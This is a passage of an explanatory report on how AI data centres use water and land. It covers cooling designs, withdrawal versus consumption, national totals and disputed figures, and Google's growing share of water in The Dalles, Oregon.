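# AI data centres' use of land and water: national figures and local disputes

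## How data centres use water and land, and how each is counted

A data centre is a building or campus full of computer servers, which store files, run websites and, increasingly, train and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. Nearly all the electricity the servers use turns into heat, which the operator must continuously move outdoors. Many operators do this by evaporating water. Data centres also occupy land, as do the power plants and transmission lines that supply them.

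A data centre can use a small share of a state's water and still strain the local supply. People who think the worry is overstated cite the share. The Louisiana Department of Conservation and Energy's *Data Center Fact Sheet*, for instance, compares the summer demand of very large sites, up to several million gallons a day, with the nearly 9 billion gallons the state uses daily. A site taking 5 million gallons would account for about 0.06% of that total. However, *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that there is no "national reservoir" for data centres to tap. They buy treated water from a local utility, whose pipes, pumps and treatment plants can deliver only so much on a hot day. Similarly, a campus too small to notice on a national map may replace several farms in one township.

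Both sides quote figures, and the figures often measure different things. Most of the differences start with the cooling equipment.

### From the chip to the outside air

*Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) reviews the methods researchers use and suggests following the heat as a simple way to understand a cooling system. In a midsize or large data centre, the heat usually passes through three circuits, which engineers call loops.

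The IT cooling loop removes heat from the servers by passing a cool fluid through their racks. In an air-cooled hall, fans blow air through the racks. In a liquid-cooled hall, pumps push treated water, or water mixed with glycol, through pipes that often end in metal plates fixed directly to the chips. AI racks draw so much power that they often need liquid cooling, but air still removes about 20% or more of the heat in liquid-cooled AI racks, according to Han and colleagues.

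The primary cooling loop carries the heat out of the hall. Warm fluid from the racks passes through a heat exchanger, where it heats a second liquid, usually chilled water, without mixing with it. The second liquid flows to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. An electric compressor cools the liquid and moves the heat to the chiller's hot side.

The outdoor heat rejection loop carries heat from the chiller's hot side and releases it outside. At many conventional data centres, this loop ends in an open cooling tower, where warm water sprays from the top while a fan draws outside air up through it. Part of the water evaporates, absorbing heat and cooling the rest enough to recirculate. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator must regularly drain some of it ("blowdown") and add fresh "makeup" water to replace both the drained water and the vapour.

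In this layout, almost all water loss occurs outdoors. Indoors, humidifiers that prevent static electricity can use millions of gallons a year at a large site, and toilets and kitchens also use some water. Both amounts are small compared with what a cooling tower uses.

Some designs omit one or two cooling loops. About 90% of the time, Amazon cools its servers by blowing outside air past them and out again. When the outside air is warmer than roughly 85°F (29°C), the company first draws it through a soaked absorbent material, and the evaporating water cools it by five to ten degrees. Masanet describes another design, without a chiller, in which liquid from the chips passes its heat to a "dry cooler", a large radiator with fans. If the chips can accept liquid at 45°C, a dry cooler can cool it enough in air as warm as 40°C, and in most climates the air is no warmer than that for most hours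 of the year.

### Closed loops that still evaporate water

One of the first questions a community asks about a new data centre is "Are you going to use our water?", according to *Closed-loop cooling in Oracle AI data centers* (Grizzel, 2026). Developers often answer that the cooling is closed-loop. This is accurate for the pipes at the chips, where a fixed amount of fluid recirculates, and the primary loop is always closed too. Neither fact shows whether rejecting the heat outdoors uses water, and Masanet warns analysts not to assume that closed-loop heat rejection is waterless.

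The types of outdoor equipment that Masanet lists show why:

| Outdoor equipment | Is the circulating fluid sealed in? | Does water evaporate? |
|---|---|---|
| Open cooling tower | No | Yes, whenever the tower runs |
| Closed-circuit cooling tower | Yes | Yes, from a spray over the sealed circuit |
| Dry cooler with evaporative ("adiabatic") assistance | Yes | Yes, when operators spray water into the incoming air |
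| Dry cooler | Yes | No |

People use "closed-loop" loosely enough to misunderstand one another. In *Analyst Notes*, an explainer from the data organisation USAFacts, Trygve M. (2026) reserves "true closed-loop" for a system that never exposes its water to the air and needs only occasional top-ups. A developer who uses "closed-loop" for the chip loop alone may be describing a building that still evaporates water through equipment on its roof.

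Two planned Meta campuses show that data centres with closed-loop cooling can use very different amounts of water, depending on their outdoor equipment. Meta (2026) says its campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will have a "closed-loop, liquid-cooled system" and will use no water "for a majority of the year". For the rest of the year, the city has agreed to reserve up to 8 million gallons a day (MGD; 1 MGD is about 3.8 million litres), which Han and colleagues attribute to evaporative cooling on the hottest days. Actual use could stay well below that limit. In Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, the company plans a closed loop with dry coolers, and Meta's *Advancing Water Stewardship in Our Data Center Communities* (2025) puts expected annual use below that of two full-service restaurants.

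Filling a sealed loop takes little water. Masanet estimates that the chilled-water loop of a large data centre, with 100 megawatts (MW) of computing equipment, needs a one-time fill of about 0.5 to 1.5 million litres, as much as three to eight average American homes use indoors in a year.

### What the water figures count

Withdrawal is the water a user takes from a river, an aquifer or a utility, whether or not it later goes back. Consumption is the part that does not go back, mostly because it evaporates. A shower, for example, consumes almost none of the water it withdraws, because the water drains to a treatment works and usually on to a river. According to Han and colleagues, homes consume 5–15% of the water they withdraw, while data centres consume 70–90%.

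Utilities lose water through leaking mains, so they take more from a river than the data centre's meter records. Masanet calls the metered quantity the "input" and keeps "withdrawal" for what is taken from the natural source. Companies usually report the metered quantity as withdrawal.

Direct water use happens on the data centre's own site. Indirect use happens at the power plants that supply it, where steam turbines need cooling and hydroelectric reservoirs lose water to evaporation. Indirect use is usually larger, and *Water & Data Centers* (Water Foundation, 2026) puts it at roughly eleven times direct consumption in the United States. *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid* (Boudreau, 2026) cites an analysis by Ceres, a sustainability non-profit, that also found indirect use to be larger. Direct use may still matter more in a local dispute, because it is mostly drinking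 water from the public system that also supplies the neighbours, while power plants mostly take untreated water, often far from the data centre. Some operators avoid this conflict by buying treated wastewater, and Amazon runs 26 facilities entirely on it.

Estimates of indirect water use are also less certain, above all where the grid relies on dams. An analyst can attribute all the evaporation from a reservoir to hydropower, or subtract the water the land would have lost without the dam and divide the rest among hydropower, irrigation and flood control. In one American case Masanet cites, the first method gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour (kWh) and the second gives 4.32. Thermal power plants consume less than 5 litres per kWh, whatever their cooling system.

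Engineers measure the efficiency of a site's cooling by its water usage effectiveness, or WUE: the litres consumed on site for each kWh that the computing equipment uses. A companion measure, power usage effectiveness (PUE), divides all the electricity a site uses by the electricity its computers use, so that a PUE of 1.1 means 10% extra for fans, pumps, chillers and losses. Put together, they give Masanet's formula for total water use, here in words:

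total water = (computing electricity × WUE) + (computing electricity × PUE × litres per kWh at the power plants)

The first product is direct use and the second indirect.

WUE figures are not always comparable. The original definition, from an industry body called the Green Grid, used "annual water usage" as the numerator without specifying whether that meant water withdrawn or water consumed. One large operator in Han and colleagues' sample reports 0.13 litres per kWh based on withdrawal, which they convert to 0.10 based on consumption. Comparisons with an industry average also depend on which average is used. Amazon reports 0.12 for 2025 and calls this seven times better than an industry average of 0.84, whereas Han and colleagues calculate an average of 0.55 for five of the largest operators in the United States in 2024.

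An annual WUE also doesn't show how water use varies over the year. Water engineers size pipes and treatment plants for peak-day demand, the most a user takes on any one day. The peaking factor is that peak divided by average daily demand, so a household that averages 300 gallons a day and uses 600 on its peak day has a peaking factor of 2. Data centres that evaporate water only in hot weather have much higher peaking factors, and Han and colleagues use 4.5 as a cautious industry average for planning. A low annual total does little to help a utility meet this demand, because it must supply the peak from its spare capacity, which is what it can still promise after meeting its commitments to existing users.

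### Water against electricity

An operator could stop evaporating water by fitting dry coolers and, where necessary, running chillers, but this uses more electricity. A dry cooler can cool its fluid only to a few degrees above the air temperature, while an evaporating system works towards the wet-bulb temperature, the lowest that air can reach when water evaporates into it. In dry weather the wet-bulb temperature is much lower than the air temperature, at about 21°C when the air is at 38°C and 20% humidity. Without evaporation, the fans must spin faster, and their power rises roughly with the cube of their speed. If that is not enough, the chillers must start.

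The most quoted estimate of the electricity saving comes from Amazon. In its announcement of campuses in northwest Louisiana, which the American Public Power Association reproduced, the company expected to need water for less than 13% of the year and to cut electricity demand by 25–35% when the regional grid reaches its summer peak. In return, it plans to spend up to $400 million on public water infrastructure there (Amazon, 2026). Elsewhere, Amazon says that chillers need 25–35% more electricity, which is not equivalent, because if a system draws 25% less than a chiller, the chiller draws 33% more. The range is best taken as a company's approximation.

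Han and colleagues give a wider range of 10–35% for peak summer conditions, based on several industry disclosures. The difference is smaller over a whole year. They compare two data centres that one company runs in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has an average PUE 6.4–10.2% higher than the one that relies on it.

Local residents water their lawns on the same afternoons that the grid is strained, so evaporative cooling reduces the load on the grid but adds to the load on the water utility. Where the utility has no spare capacity, the operator may have to choose dry cooling, which uses more electricity. Han and colleagues object that people then count the site as having no water demand, although it would have used water if the utility could have supplied it.

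Masanet expects the trade-off to ease as chips accept warmer liquid, because dry coolers could then run efficiently in many places. Han and colleagues partly agree, but note that the air-cooled share of the equipment still needs cooler conditions and that evaporation still saves fan power on the hottest days. For now, data centres are being built with both dry and evaporative cooling. Mohammad Islam, a computer engineer at the University of Texas at Arlington, told Lopez (2026, *Data center debate needs more transparency*) that operators cannot run dry systems all year in a place like Texas.

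Dry cooling also uses water indirectly, through the extra electricity it needs. Melissa Scanlan, who directs the Center for Water Policy at UW-Milwaukee, told the *Times-Picayune* that with some closed-loop systems "you might be using more water" once electricity generation is counted. Whether that holds depends on the alternative. Cooling towers consume roughly 1.2 litres per kWh of computing. If dry cooling adds 10% to the site's electricity, as in the Nevada pair, the power plants would have to consume about 11 litres for each extra kWh to cancel the saving, more than twice the top of Masanet's range for thermal plants. The margin is much smaller against a design like Amazon's, which consumes only about 0.12 litres per kWh of computing. Replacing it with chillers for the hottest tenth of the year would cancel the saving if the plants consumed roughly 3.5 to 5 litres per extra kWh, as some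 do. Scanlan's warning is therefore a weak argument for cooling towers, but it is plausible for sites that would otherwise evaporate little water.

### One hundred megawatts for a year

A data centre whose computers draw a steady 100 MW uses 876 million kWh in a year (100,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours). Multiplying by WUE gives its direct consumption. Across the five large operators in Han and colleagues' sample, WUE in 2024 ran from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kWh:

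- at 0.10, the site consumes 88 million litres a year, or about 23 million gallons;
- at 1.36, it consumes 1.19 billion litres, or about 315 million gallons.

The average of 0.55 gives about 127 million gallons. Both ends of the range rest partly on estimates. For the lowest figure, Han and colleagues assumed that the operator consumes 75% of the water it withdraws. For the highest, they had to separate office water from data centre water and use another company's PUE. The figures cover whole company fleets, so single sites can fall outside the range.

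Household water bills record the water a home takes, not the water it evaporates, so comparing the site with households requires converting its consumption to withdrawal. If the site consumes 75% of the water it takes, it withdraws about 31 million gallons a year at the low end and 420 million at the high end. An average American home uses 138 gallons a day indoors, so that is enough for the indoor use of about 600 to 8,300 homes.

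Indirect water use, at power stations that may be in another county, can far exceed the low figure for on-site use. With a PUE of 1.11, the average for the same operators, each litre of water the power stations consume per kWh adds about 257 million gallons a year.

Han and colleagues estimate peak-day water needs for two 100 MW designs. One uses cooling towers all year, with a WUE of 1.2 and a peaking factor of 2.5. The other uses evaporation only to assist cooling in summer, with a WUE of 0.15 and a peaking factor of 6.5. The second design consumes about 35 million gallons a year, an eighth of the first design's 278 million. On the peak day, however, it needs about 1 MGD of capacity, compared with 2.5 MGD for the first, with both figures rounded up for safety. Han and colleagues think 0.5 MGD may be enough if the servers are cooled with warm liquid.

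Islam complains that the industry's figures, spread over a year, may make a new data centre appear to use ten times less water than an older one while it puts "the same amount of pressure on the system" in summer. Han and colleagues' planning figures support a milder version of this complaint. The newer design lowers the peak by a factor of two and a half to five, which is much less than it lowers the total. These figures are for 100 MW of capacity, which is no longer large. The Lebanon campus has a planned capacity of 1,000 MW, and most of the figures would be ten times as large for a site of that size.

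### Counting land

Land figures for data centres differ mainly in which area they count. The smallest measure is the building footprint, the ground under the buildings, which is about 23 acres for each million square feet of single-storey building. The site area is all the land the developer controls, including electrical substations, generators, cooling equipment, roads, stormwater ponds, open ground that separates the campus from its neighbours, and land held for later phases.

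*Rural Americans are Concerned About the Impact of Data Centers* (White, Low and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the property firm JLL that a modern AI data centre needs 500 to 800 acres (about 200 to 325 hectares), with some needing more. Four million square feet of single-storey halls would cover 92 acres, or 18% of a 500-acre site, so a developer who quotes the building footprint and a neighbour who quotes the site area can give figures for the same project that differ about fivefold. Site area usually matters more to farmers, because land that a developer has fenced and graded seldom returns to crops, even where nothing is built on it. White and colleagues note that many rural data centres are built on farmland.

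Neither figure includes the land that supplies the electricity. Some developers now build gas plants beside their data centres, which adds to the site area. Others buy power from distant solar farms, which commonly need five to ten acres per megawatt. At that rate, the 200 MW of solar capacity that Amazon has supported in Louisiana would cover 1,000 to 2,000 acres. Those panels feed the general grid, so one could reasonably attribute only part of that land to the data centres.

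The land used by transmission lines is even harder to count. A high-voltage line with a corridor 200 feet wide covers about 24 acres per mile. The landowner can usually keep farming under the wires, but cannot build there and has to steer machinery around the towers. A count of a project's land use may include the whole corridor or only the ground under the towers.

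## The United States as a whole: the argument from small totals

The case that people worry too much about data centres' water use is strongest for the United States as a whole. Andy Masley, a blogger in Washington, D.C., makes it most fully in a long post, which he has since corrected. He thinks AI uses too little water to deserve a boycott or national attention as an environmental problem, and that this would change only if AI grew 50 times faster than forecasters expect. His case is mostly arithmetic, so readers can check it.

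### From gallons to a percentage

Masley counts water consumed, not water withdrawn. By his figures, American data centres consumed about 50 million gallons a day (MGD) on site in 2023, and 200–250 MGD including the power plants that supplied them. The country consumes about 132 billion gallons of freshwater a day, according to a published estimate of the national water footprint that he cites. On-site use is therefore about 0.04% of national consumption, and the total including power plants is a little under 0.2%.

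Most of those data centres ran the ordinary internet. He assumes that AI used about 20% of their electricity and the same share of their water, which comes to roughly 10 MGD on site, or 0.008% of national consumption. The utility in his home town of Webster, Massachusetts, delivers 1.4 MGD to 16,000 people, so by this estimate AI in American data centres used about as much water as eight towns of that size.

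He uses a forecast that data centres' electricity use will triple by 2030 and assumes that their water use will grow in proportion. On-site consumption would then reach 150 MGD, about 0.1% of current US water consumption. He also uses a forecast that AI's electricity use will grow tenfold, so AI would account for about 100 of the 150 MGD.

He compares data centres' on-site water consumption with other uses. In 2023 it was about 3% of what American golf courses consume, and in 2030 it would be 8%. The 2030 amount would also equal the water that farmers put on 260 square miles of irrigated corn, about 1% of the national total for that crop. He originally wrote that it would equal 8% of the steel industry's consumption too, but he now thinks his source mistook steel's withdrawals for its consumption. He says a figure for mining in one of his charts is also for withdrawals. The golf and corn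 comparisons are sounder, because most irrigation water is lost to the air from plants and soil.

Masley's argument ends by comparing chatbot use with one person's water footprint. The average American's is 422 gallons a day (about 1,600 litres), mostly from growing food, making goods and generating electricity. Citing a Google study, he estimates that one chatbot prompt uses about 2 millilitres of water including the power plant's, and 0.3 on site. At 2 millilitres each, 800,000 prompts would use as much water as an average American does in a day, and 2,550 would use as much as making one sheet of paper. He understates his case when he says a person's daily footprint is about 300,000 times the on-site water for a prompt, since 1,600 litres divided by 0.3 millilitres is more than five million.

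He writes that data centres "can sometimes stress local water systems in the way other industries do" and need careful planning. He accepts that construction has damaged groundwater in a few places, and that data centres have helped to push up water bills in one county (Newton, in Georgia). He also limits his conclusion to the United States. He advises towns to judge a data centre as they would a factory, and to weigh the water it uses against the tax revenue, which he thinks is far higher per gallon than in most industries.

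He recommends articles by Brian Potter, Hannah Ritchie and Matthew Yglesias, who argue along the same lines. Technology companies facing local opposition also point to the water used by agriculture and by lawns, on which Americans put 3.2 trillion gallons a year, as Boudreau reports. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, sees no national shortage, and its *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026) finds plenty of water overall in the eastern states. But ITIF does see significant shortages in dry regions such as Arizona, and it wants states to set policy for each watershed.

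### Checking the inputs

The on-site figure agrees with other published figures. The Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* gives 66 billion litres for 2023, which is 17.4 billion gallons, or 48 million gallons a day. That is about triple the 21.2 billion litres it gives for 2014. The Water Foundation puts current consumption at 17–19 billion gallons a year. Both match a single estimate by the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research centre, so they are probably not independent. The laboratory's study came before much of the AI boom and left out power plants that developers build beside their data centres. Trygve M. points out that federal agencies collect little data that could be used to test the estimate.

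Masley's total, which includes power plants, looks low. The analysis that the Water Foundation cites puts indirect consumption at 211 billion gallons in 2023. Adding the 17 billion gallons consumed on site gives about 625 MGD, two and a half to three times Masley's total, and raises the share of national consumption from under 0.2% to nearly 0.5%.

Most of the gap comes from how much water each analyst assigns to a kilowatt-hour. Masley quotes the laboratory's factor of 4.52 litres per kWh for the power plants that supply data centres, and at that rate 211 billion gallons corresponds to about 177 billion kWh. His 200–250 MGD is possible only if the plants consumed between 1.2 and 1.6 litres per kWh. That is close to the lowest American factor that Masanet found, 1.11, which excludes hydroelectric dams. Leaving out most of the evaporation from reservoirs is defensible, since dams also serve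 other purposes, and elsewhere in the post he halves a similar factor because he distrusts the assumptions behind it. But he does not say that his headline total is a low estimate.

He acknowledges that the 20% share for AI is a rough assumption. It also matters less each year. He projects that AI will use two-thirds of data centres' on-site water by 2030, so excluding the ordinary internet's share will reduce the total much less than it does now.

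Masanet's growth forecast, a tripling of the 2023 figure to about 530 billion kWh, is near the middle of the published range. He cites a 2026 summary by EPRI, an electricity research institute, of nine projections for 2030, which run from 235 billion to over 1,000 billion kWh. At 1,000 billion kWh, with no change in water use per kWh, on-site consumption would be about 270 MGD, or 0.2% of the national total. To reach 1%, data centres would have to consume about 27 times as much water on site as they did in 2023. His national conclusion about on-site water would therefore hold even if the forecast had a large error.

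Estimates of how much power plants add to on-site use vary far more:

- Morrison and Moore, in *Data Centers Consume 80-215% More Water When Power Generation Is Included*, written for the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, put the extra water at about one to two times the on-site amount.
- Bluefield Research, a market research firm, expects power generation to make up 72% of data centres' water consumption by the end of the decade, according to ESG Dive. That is about two and a half times the on-site amount.
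- The Berkeley laboratory's figure for 2023 is 12 times.
- Meta reports more than 20 times for its own data centres in 2024, as Boudreau notes.

These analysts studied different power plants and different years, but the multiple of total to on-site water use is also a poor measure. Masley gives the example of two imaginary data centres on the same grid, whose power plants consume 4 litres per kWh. One consumes 2 litres per kWh on site, so its total is three times its on-site use. The other consumes 0.1 litres per kWh on site, so its total is 41 times its on-site use. A reporter could accuse the second of hiding far more water, although it consumes about a third less in total.

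Adding cooling water and power-plant water together also hides who competes for each. The Salata Institute's *Study maps water footprint of AI data centers* (2026) reports that the Harvard researchers Gianluca Guidi and Francesca Dominici treat them as separate problems. A grid with more solar panels would reduce the water used by power plants, but not the cooling water that a town supplies.

### What the denominator does

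Masley's 150 million gallons a day for 2030 is about 55 billion gallons a year. Han and colleagues project that data centres will consume 60–110 billion gallons on site that year if their water efficiency stays at its 2024 level, and about half as much if it improves by 10% a year. The low end of the first range is close to Masley's figure, yet he reports about 0.1% and they report 4–7%.

He divides by all the freshwater the country consumes, most of it on farms, while they divide by what the customers of public water systems consume, which their figures imply is about 4,200 MGD. This is much less than the 39,000 MGD those systems withdraw, because customers other than data centres consume only about 12% of the water they take. Data centres consume about 75%, so their share of a system's consumption is about six times their share of its withdrawals.

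The table shows data centres' on-site water use as a share of three different totals. The row on withdrawals is based on the assumption that data centres consume 75% of the water they withdraw.

| Denominator | Size | 2023 (48 MGD consumed) | 2030 (150 MGD consumed) | 2030 (60–110 billion gallons a year consumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US freshwater consumption | 132,000 MGD | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.12–0.23% |
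| Withdrawals by public water systems | 39,000 MGD | 0.16% | 0.5% | 0.6–1.1% |
| Consumption by public water systems' customers | about 4,200 MGD | 1.1% | 3.6% | 4–7% |

The first row is for readers who want to know whether data centres are draining the country's freshwater, or whether to feel guilty about using a chatbot. It compares data centres with alfalfa, corn and golf, and Masley is right that data centres use very little water by comparison. The second row is for a national planner who needs to know how much more treated water utilities must produce over a year. The third shows how much less water comes back through the sewers, which matters to towns downstream and to cities that clean and reuse their wastewater.

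None of the rows shows whether a utility can supply one more customer on its hottest day, because that depends on the utility's spare capacity.

Masley anticipates the objection that data centres use the public water supply. He replies that treating freshwater is cheap, at roughly $1 per thousand gallons, so treating 100 million gallons a day for AI in 2030 would cost $100,000 daily. Even in an extreme case, where all of AI's growth happens in the four counties with the most data centres and households there pay the whole cost, he calculates that their spending on water would rise by roughly 3%. He adds that a large, steady customer helps a utility spread its fixed costs, and cites research linking a 1% rise in a utility's output to a 0.16% fall in the cost of each gallon.

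This is a good reply where a utility has spare water and treatment capacity. But it covers only the cost of treatment and leaves out new pipes, pumps and plants, which Han and colleagues value at around $10 billion nationally through 2030. He also has a steady customer in mind, and a data centre that takes most of its water in the hottest weeks is not one.

### A 24-fold spread for one country and one year

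Analysts who agree on the denominator can still reach very different totals. Masanet collected 31 studies that estimate data centres' water use across whole regions. Nine in ten had appeared since 2023, and more than half covered the United States. He drew up 14 best practices and scored each study against them. The practices include defining "consumption", justifying each input, giving a range instead of a single number, and comparing like with like.

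To show how much the choices matter, he estimated American data centres' water consumption in 2030 twice, once with low inputs and once with high ones, all from published work. Both estimates use the formula that adds on-site water to power-plant water. The last two rows below follow from his inputs.

| Input for 2030 | Low | High | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing electricity (billion kWh) | 295 | 612 | 2.1 |
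| WUE (litres per kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 | 11 |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.7 |
| Water at power plants (litres per kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 | 6.8 |
| On-site consumption (billion gallons) | 17 | 404 | 24 |
| Total consumption (billion gallons) | 107 | 2,555 | 24 |

Electricity demand explains only a factor of two in the difference between the two estimates. The rest comes from the amount of water used per kilowatt-hour, mainly at power plants, which account for about 84% of the water in both.

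When power plants are counted, the argument from small totals depends on the inputs. Data centres would consume 0.2% of the nation's freshwater in 2030 with the low inputs and more than 5% with the high inputs, which is not a negligible share. On-site consumption alone stays below 1% either way.

Neither end of the range is a good forecast. The high WUE is twice what Han and colleagues assume for a site that runs cooling towers all year, and about four and a half times the average for their five large operators. The high power-plant factor comes from 1995–2000 data, by way of a 2003 paper and a 2016 report, and many old coal plants have closed since then. At the low end, on-site consumption in 2030 is the same 66 billion litres as in 2023, so the estimate assumes that better cooling will cancel out all the growth in computing. It also counts no water for hydropower. Masanet built the two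 cases from several studies' assumptions, so the 24-fold figure is the range those assumptions allow, and no two published totals need be that far apart. The most extreme electricity forecasts would widen the range further.

Hydropower causes much of the difficulty in estimating indirect water use, because the choice of method can change the amount of water attributed to a dam's electricity twentyfold. Yet 85% of the studies that estimated indirect use neither acknowledged hydropower nor explained how they had counted evaporation from reservoirs. Water use per kWh also varies between grids. ITIF gives 2.1 gallons for the Pacific Northwest, where dams supply much of the power, and 0.13 for California.

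More of the studies listed their inputs than justified them. About half gave no reason for their choice of WUE, and about 80% used a value that did not clearly fit the places, years or equipment studied. Only 35% defined their water terms unambiguously. Of the 18 studies that compared data centres with some everyday use of water, 11 made comparisons that were wrong, vague or unsourced, so the kind of error Masley made about steel is common even among researchers.

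Public interest has grown faster than the research. Masanet counted about 8,000 English-language news stories on data centres and water in 2021, and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. Jonathan Koomey, who has long studied data centres' energy use, told Trellis for its article *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* that companies face "numbers that are all over the place".

### A bottle of water for every email

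The *Washington Post* reported that writing an email with ChatGPT uses a whole bottle of water. Masley calls the article the most influential ever written about ChatGPT and the environment. He calculates that the figure is 50 to 250 times too high, so if the bottle holds half a litre, an email would use 2 to 10 millilitres. He estimates that the data centre itself consumes about half a millilitre of that.

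Google's figures are similar, at 0.3 millilitres on site and about 2 in all, though they are a company's numbers for its own systems. At 2 millilitres each, 250 prompts would use a half-litre bottle of water, so the headline is far off for an email. Prompts vary in how much work they require, however. A request that keeps an AI system running for hours uses far more electricity, and so far more water, than a short email. The per-prompt figure shows that an ordinary user's habit is harmless, but a town cannot use it alone to work out how much water a campus will need, because that also depends on how many prompts the campus handles and how it sheds the heat.

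### Shorter showers in San Antonio

Several outlets reported that data centres in the San Antonio area had used 463 million gallons of water while the authorities were asking Texans to take shorter showers. The *Economic Times* ran the story under a headline about Texans showering less because of AI. Masley points out that the 463 million gallons covered two years, or about 640,000 gallons a day. Texas uses 13 billion gallons a day, so the data centres accounted for 0.005% of the state's water use.

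That comparison makes the share look smaller than it should, because it sets one city's data centres against a whole state. San Antonio itself, with roughly 1.5 million people, is the fairer comparison. At 138 gallons per home per day for indoor use, the data centres' 640,000 gallons a day would supply about 4,600 homes. They were therefore a minor user in the city too on an average day, and the drought is a much better explanation for the request. Because the figure is a two-year average, use may still have been heavy in the hottest weeks, when droughts tend to be worst.

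Masley concedes that 463 million gallons is far too low for the whole state. He cites another estimate, about 50 billion gallons for Texas data centres in 2025, and calculates that this is 1.1% of the state's water use. He treats a change of that size as normal for a state that large. *Newsweek*, which he quotes, gave 49 billion gallons, "primarily for cooling". It said this could supply millions of households, but that much water would cover the indoor use of just under one million.

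A bigger problem is that the estimate is more than twice the 17–19 billion gallons that the Water Foundation gives for on-site consumption in the whole country. Either it includes water used by power plants, in which case most of that water never came from the supply for Texans' showers, or it is much too high. On-site use is therefore probably no more than 1.1% of the state's water, and likely well below that.

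### 10.4 million acre-feet in seven states

In September 2026 the technology site TechRadar published a much larger figure. *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water* (Amir, 2026) reported that data centres in seven states consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water a year, more than all the cities in California. An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons.

The number comes from Ceres' *Water Behind the Watts*, published that August. It estimates that data centres in Virginia, Texas, California, Illinois, Georgia, Ohio and Arizona, which host about half of the country's data centres, depend on 3.4 trillion gallons (10.4 million acre-feet) of freshwater a year for their electricity. The estimate covers only water at power plants, not water that cools servers. A Bloomberg Law article, which the Water Education Foundation summarised, made the comparison with California's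 cities, whose average demand is about 8 million acre-feet.

The power plants also did not consume most of this water. Trellis describes the 3.4 trillion gallons as withdrawals, which fits the arithmetic. If the seven states' data centres used about 100 billion kWh, a little over half of the national figure for 2023, the total is nearly 130 litres per kWh. Thermal power plants consume less than 5 litres per kWh, but Masanet lists withdrawals that can exceed 200 litres, because some plants run river water past their condensers once and return it. At the Berkeley laboratory's consumption factor, generating the same electricity would consume about 0.4 million acre-feet, a twentieth of what California's cities use.

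California accounts for almost 1.4 trillion gallons of the total, more than any other state, and Trellis attributes this to the state's dams. Evaporation from their reservoirs, which ESG Dive mentions, can hardly explain so much. Even at 84 litres per kWh, the highest of the American averages that Masanet compares, California's data centres would have to use more than 60 billion kWh of hydropower to evaporate that much water, well over half of the electricity that data centres in all seven states use. The figure probably includes water that turned the turbines and flowed on downstream. Some published factors count this water as withdrawn, which can make withdrawals more than a thousand times as large as consumption. ITIF's figure for California, one of the lowest in the country, counts only consumption.

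Ceres also had little measured data. Only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in its analysis reported their water use, according to Boudreau. Ceres applied standard factors from the World Resources Institute, a research organisation, to the rest, then assigned data centres a share of each state's water in proportion to their share of its electricity. Kirsten James, who directs Ceres's water programme, acknowledged that the analysis was not a precise science, but said it was "at least directionally" informative.

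People in this debate have long confused water withdrawal with water consumption. Masley says that Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* implies that AI will consume 1.7 trillion gallons of drinking water by 2027. According to him, the study behind that number projected that users would return about 90% of the water to its source, and only 3% of the total was drinkable. The book also contained a thousandfold unit error about a data centre in Chile.

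Large withdrawals can cause problems even when nearly all the water goes back. A power plant cooled with river water has to cut its output when the river runs too low or too warm. About two-thirds of the plants Ceres examined are in areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress.

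## Oregon: Google in The Dalles and Amazon in Morrow County

The Dalles, a city of about 16,200 people in north-central Oregon, has had Google data centres since the mid-2000s. Masley says data centres take a higher share of the local water there than anywhere else. He argues that even there they do not harm residents' access to water, because they behave like any other private industry. Google used an average of 1.19 million gallons a day in the city in 2024, which was about 0.003% of what American public water systems withdraw but a third of what the city's customers used.

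The Dalles lies on the Columbia River, but the federal government controls the river's water and generally keeps new industrial users from drawing on it. The area also gets less than half as much rain as Portland (Rogoway, 2022, *Google’s Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*). About 80% of the city's water normally comes from mountain streams, and three wells add to it in summer.

### Google's growing share

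City records give Google's water use in The Dalles for most years since 2012. *We Now Know How Much Water Google's Oregon Data Centers Use* (Moss, 2022) lists the figures up to 2021. *The Dalles' mayor called OPB's data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026) gives those for 2023 and 2024, and *The Dalles faces a $259 million water rebuild* (Columbia Community Connection, 2026) has the latest.

| Year | Google's use (million gallons) | Daily average (MGD) |
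|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 104 | 0.29 |
| 2013 | 109 | 0.30 |
| 2014 | 132 | 0.36 |
| 2015 | 148 | 0.41 |
| 2016 | 113 | 0.31 |
| 2017 | 124 | 0.34 |
| 2018 | 151 | 0.41 |
| 2019 | 233 | 0.64 |
| 2020 | 280 | 0.76 |
| 2021 | 355 | 0.97 |
| 2023 | 384 | 1.05 |
| 2024 | 434 | 1.19 |
| 2025 | 550 | 1.51 |

Google's share of the city's water use was 12% in 2012, 29% in 2021 and about a third in 2024. Rogoway, who covers the company for *The Oregonian*, has since told Columbia Journalism Review that it is 40%. That is consistent with Google's 2025 use of 550 million gallons, which would be just under 40% of the total if everyone else used as much as in 2024. The earlier shares imply that Google accounts for roughly three-quarters of the growth in the city's water use between 2012 and 2024, while the population grew by about 12%.

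The City of The Dalles' *2024 Drinking Water Quality Report* (2025) puts the water delivered in 2024 at 1.62 billion gallons. Google's use was 27% of that, and leaks probably explain why this share is lower than the one based on a smaller total. The city loses about 17.5% of its water, and subtracting that loss raises Google's share to about a third.

Google (2023) reported consuming almost 275 million gallons of water in The Dalles in 2021, or 77% of the amount the city metered to it, and compared this with what three large cherry farms might use. Elsewhere it compared its use with that of 1.8 golf courses in the American Southwest. The nine-hole course in The Dalles uses about 20 million gallons a year, so 275 million gallons would water about 14 courses like it for a year.

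### The trade-secret dispute

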